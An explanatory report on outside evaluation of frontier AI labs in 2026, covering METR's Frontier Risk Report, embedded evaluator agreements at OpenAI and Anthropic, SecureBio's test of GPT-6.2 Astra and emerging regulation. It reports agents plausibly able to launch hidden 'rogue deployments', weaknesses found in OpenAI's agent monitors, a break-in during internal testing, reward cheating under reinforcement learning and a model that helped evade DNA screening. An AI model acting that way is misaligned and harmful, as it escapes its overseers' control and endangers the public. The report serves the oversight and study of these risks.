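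## May to December 2026: evaluators inside the labs and new legal duties

Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI launched it in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI agreed that six Apollo researchers would work inside the company for four months. The agreement gives Apollo much more time, but to study how OpenAI trains, tests and uses its models rather than to check the next one before launch. Several evaluators and developers took up this kind of continuing assessment in 2026, partly because a test just before release comes too late for some risks.

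### Assessing a company instead of a single model

In November 2025, METR set out a plan to regularly assess the risk that each developer would lose control of its AI systems, and to combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. It published the first of these, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

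The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR investigated three things:

- What the agents could do. METR used six sets of tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
- Whether they would attempt something harmful. METR relied mainly on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and on the incentives that training created. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.
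- Whether safeguards would stop them. The companies described their monitoring, and a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitors.

Incidents from real use have an advantage over staged scenarios because the model is less likely to have changed its behavior to look good to an evaluator.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

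According to METR, its broad analysis and deep access let it put a bound on the risk of rogue deployments without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR is judging its own work, and much of the evidence came from the companies. But an evaluator who tests one model through an API could hardly reach any conclusion about this risk, because it depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

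Tests at release also miss problems that appear during training or internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group inside the company access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release evaluations hadn't caught, and it paused access. It attributes the failures to the model's persistence, which gives it more chances to do something unwanted. Because these were the company's own evaluations, the short time given to outside evaluators doesn't explain why the failures were missed.

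The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 also came from OpenAI's own testing, not from a product customers were using. An outside test just before launch could easily have come too late to prevent it.

Some questions are about a company rather than its models. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, something an evaluator couldn't have learned by prompting a finished model. The report led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

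Periodic assessments can miss new models too. The Frontier Risk Report covers a period that ended in March, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, before METR published the report. A company could also start using a much stronger model internally the day after an assessment ends. Periodic assessments therefore work better alongside release tests than in place of them.

Another option is to delay internal use. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to a brief notice alongside EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That is ten weekdays, half the EU code's norm. Outside evaluators would have an unusually early testing window if they could use the model during the wait, but it's unclear whether they can.

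### Six days and three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate the Hugging Face incident on its premises, initially for two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had too many internal records to read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

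METR and Redwood Research also ran a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and the dates span 16 weekdays, so they had at most 32 working days in total. According to a Reuters report on CNA, the researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

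The researchers found several weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended and seven weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a summary and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. A company has good reason to keep the details of a security flaw private, at least until it has fixed the flaw, but it can do that and still disclose that something was redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected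 greater transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. He proposed, among other measures, that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. These evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models are aligned, meaning they do what their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

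Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

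Together that comes to at least $400 million a year, about 27 times the $15 million METR said it could use in 2026. If the two companies spend it, and enough goes to training evaluators, it could do a lot to relieve the shortage of specialists. But the figure is an expectation, and Anthropic acknowledged that many details of how embedded evaluation would work were undecided and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

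The AI Evaluator Forum proposed some on the same day. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks for at least the following:

- Independence. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.
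- Variety. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Openness. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should also be able to speak to a company's board without going through its managers.
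- Protection from retaliation. Evaluators should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that they will keep their funding after an unflattering result.
- Access. Evaluators should get what a company gives its own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories included staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce (a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI models), though everyone signed in a personal capacity. These organisations stand to gain from better access, so their staff's support isn't surprising. The conditions are still a useful standard because they are much more specific than a promise of "employee-like" access.

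Four days later, OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use. But without a deadline, it could delay a finding until a newer model has replaced the one it describes, and OpenAI was releasing a new flagship about every ten weeks.

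### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table uses OpenAI's descriptions, as thezvi quotes them, and the assessors' own announcements.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
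| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

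Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will set its own priorities within the one run it can examine. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October. The two had also agreed in principle on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but hadn't settled its scope.

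Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December. Apollo's six people get four months, or about 520 person-days if they all work full time without holidays. That is about 16 times what METR and Redwood had in the summer. At OpenAI's recent pace, four months would cover one or two flagship releases. Whether Apollo could say anything about those models before launch depends on which models and periods its agreement includes.

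#### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

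The first three are claims that something didn't happen, so a clean result applies only to the records Apollo saw. OpenAI's control over those records therefore matters more for a reassuring conclusion than for an alarming one.

OpenAI has considerable control over Apollo's access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, study training runs along with the model's reasoning and rewards, and send prompts to intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

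Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR.

A separate rule limits what Apollo can publish from these conversations. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes an employee's account much less useful when OpenAI holds the only other evidence.

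Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood had no such right.

#### How the access compares with an employee's

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics quickly concluded that the agreements didn't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In its descriptions, OpenAI promises contact with researchers only to Apollo and Transluce, which fits her count. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can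 tell evaluators what they are missing.

thezvi welcomed the agreements and called the partners credible, but made a further criticism. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was one of the main jobs that Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators, and more time on the existing projects wouldn't cover it.

thezvi also quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but they also worked closely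 on the Hugging Face investigation and know what an employee can normally see. thezvi thinks the dismissals could make other staff reluctant to speak to evaluators.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

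Both sides can be right about the facts. OpenAI is giving evaluators much more than before, since a normal pre-release test doesn't include access to training data, monitoring records or the company's own alignment tests. But this is still not the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is stronger evidence than the critics' comments because Transluce negotiated the terms and had no obvious reason to understate them. The lack of standards doesn't fully explain the gap, since the AI Evaluator Forum had published a detailed proposal two months earlier.

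Early reports from Apollo's pilot are not encouraging. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The article gives little context for the quotation, so it isn't clear whether Meinke meant the whole pilot or only its first stage. If he meant the whole pilot, Apollo could examine that part thoroughly in four months but would leave most of its four claims unresolved.

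OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to follow the first six weeks with a more complete assessment in early 2027. OpenAI expects it to take about eight weeks and come with broader access, but the two organisations haven't finalised the details. Anthropic described better access than OpenAI has granted, but its promise is even harder to judge because it hadn't yet worked out the terms in September.

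### Who pays, who chooses the staff and who can publish

An evaluator who spends months inside a company depends on it more than one who sends prompts from outside. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should come from a common fund or from governments in the long term. Direct payment doesn't break the Forum's conditions unless the amount depends on the findings. The ban on other significant business may be a bigger obstacle, because Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments use AI. Whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much of that business involves Anthropic. Engadget reports that Accenture will also work with other AI companies, which could make it less dependent on Anthropic but would give it more relationships to protect.

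Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and temporary workspace, much as METR uses free computing from the companies it assesses. This would be difficult to avoid, since OpenAI is unlikely to let its unreleased models run on anyone else's machines.

Evaluators that fund their own work can still face questions about their independence. Anthropic was in talks with METR about joining Anthropic's embedded evaluation, and METR would use its own funds for the work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the concern about financial dependence but not about personal ties, which are hard to avoid in a field this small.

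Goodfire has the least clear position of the four at OpenAI. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi compares this to contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less information than the other projects do about whether those models are safe.

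OpenAI must also approve each of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to the Reuters report on CNA. But a company could use the same power to exclude a researcher who had criticised it. Publishing the reason for each rejection would make this harder, but could embarrass someone who had failed a routine check.

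Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its access includes at least one. The second restriction excludes some of the most useful findings, because one of the main reasons to embed evaluators is that internal models can cause harm before the public hears of them.

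The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version of Transluce's findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to this committee. So someone outside OpenAI's management will see the findings on internal models, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them. Transluce will at least tell readers what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

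Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators examine and can set different terms for each of them. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The criticism accurately describes who controls access, but it goes too far if it implies that the results will be worthless. Apollo and Transluce can publish unfavourable conclusions and describe the restrictions on their work, but they can't make OpenAI show them something it wants to keep hidden.

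### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

Tests before release continued while these agreements took shape. SecureBio first had access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and completed its final report on 13 November. That period had 15 weekdays, or 14 business days excluding the US Veterans Day holiday, but SecureBio may not have been able to use the model on all of them. Even if its access lasted until 16 November, the day before release, it had at most 15 business days, three quarters of the EU code's norm.

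SecureBio also had less time to test the updated versions that OpenAI intended to launch. They arrived on 6 November, which left five business days before the final report. The shorter window mattered less than usual because all the versions used the same underlying checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio could therefore spend the first week measuring the model's knowledge without having to repeat that work on the new versions.

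SecureBio reported that, with OpenAI's external filters off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA screening test, while previous models at this stage had refused all of them. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky but warned that someone could apply the model's advice to a dangerous sequence.

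The repaired version refused every request on the same test, but OpenAI knew by then what kind of request had caused the problem, so the result is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new test would be. The model's own refusals matter even when the production filters block everything, because attackers may find ways around the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two of the other knowledge tests. The helpful-only version scored 69.8% on getting past DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

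This test affected a release more than most documented tests have. SecureBio needed only access early enough to leave two weeks between the first findings and the final report, not four months on the premises. The public learned about this when SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

### What the rules require

Developers agreed to all these arrangements voluntarily. The main rules and proposals differ in whether they call for outside testing, when it should happen and how long it should last.

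| Rule or proposal | Outside testing | Before release | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies promise outside assessment of their safety controls, but the accord is voluntary | Not part of OpenAI's description | Not part of OpenAI's description |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories agree to it, with two exemptions | Yes | At least 20 business days is "appropriate" for most evaluations |
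| EU draft on Commission evaluations, March 2026 | The Commission can examine a model and appoint experts | Not tied to a release | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty in force in autumn 2026 | No duty in force | No duty in force |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A company could meet that commitment by having an auditor review its monitoring once a year, without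 giving anyone access to an unreleased model.

thezvi finds it plausible that the November agreements satisfy the accord, but also notices that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's pledge. The pledge was much more demanding. If the accord becomes the standard by which companies judge themselves, evaluators may end up with less access than the companies offered in September.

The entry for the US states is based on NPR's earlier report that no law required third-party evaluation. That report may not cover laws that had passed but hadn't yet taken effect, such as New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A law can also require an audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan rather than a test of its models, which could leave evaluation windows as short as they are now.

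States can also sue developers. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested these claims yet. A lawsuit could make the company more careful and give it a reason to want outside evidence of its precautions, but only after the harm has happened.

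The EU has gone furthest towards compulsory access, though for its own officials rather than evaluators in general. In March 2026, the European Commission published a draft regulation on how it would evaluate general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act. Uuk (2026) analysed the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Under the draft, the Commission could obtain a model's weights, inspect the systems that run it and use every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It could also order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission was testing.

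This is close to what Altman promised but OpenAI's assessors didn't get. The Commission could also take urgent measures against a serious risk, including keeping a model off the market. But it would use these powers in particular investigations, and they wouldn't give METR or SecureBio a right to test each new model before launch.

The draft sets no minimum length for an evaluation and lets the Commission decide the length in each case. Uuk recommended that the length match the model's complexity and risk, and that the Commission be able to extend it at any stage. This flexibility is easier to justify than when a developer sets the window, because the Commission can give itself more time and has no product to launch.

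The draft's rules on independence cover an expert's ties to the industry over the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Uuk wanted stricter rules eventually, but proposed that experts be allowed to come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified. He also wanted experts to wait a year after an evaluation before taking a job with a developer, so that nobody could write a favourable assessment in the hope of being hired.

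The draft did not require publication of the Commission's findings. Uuk asked for public summaries with trade secrets removed. Without them, even if the Commission examined a model for months with full access, the public would know less about the result than it knows about SecureBio's three-week test of GPT-6.2 Astra.
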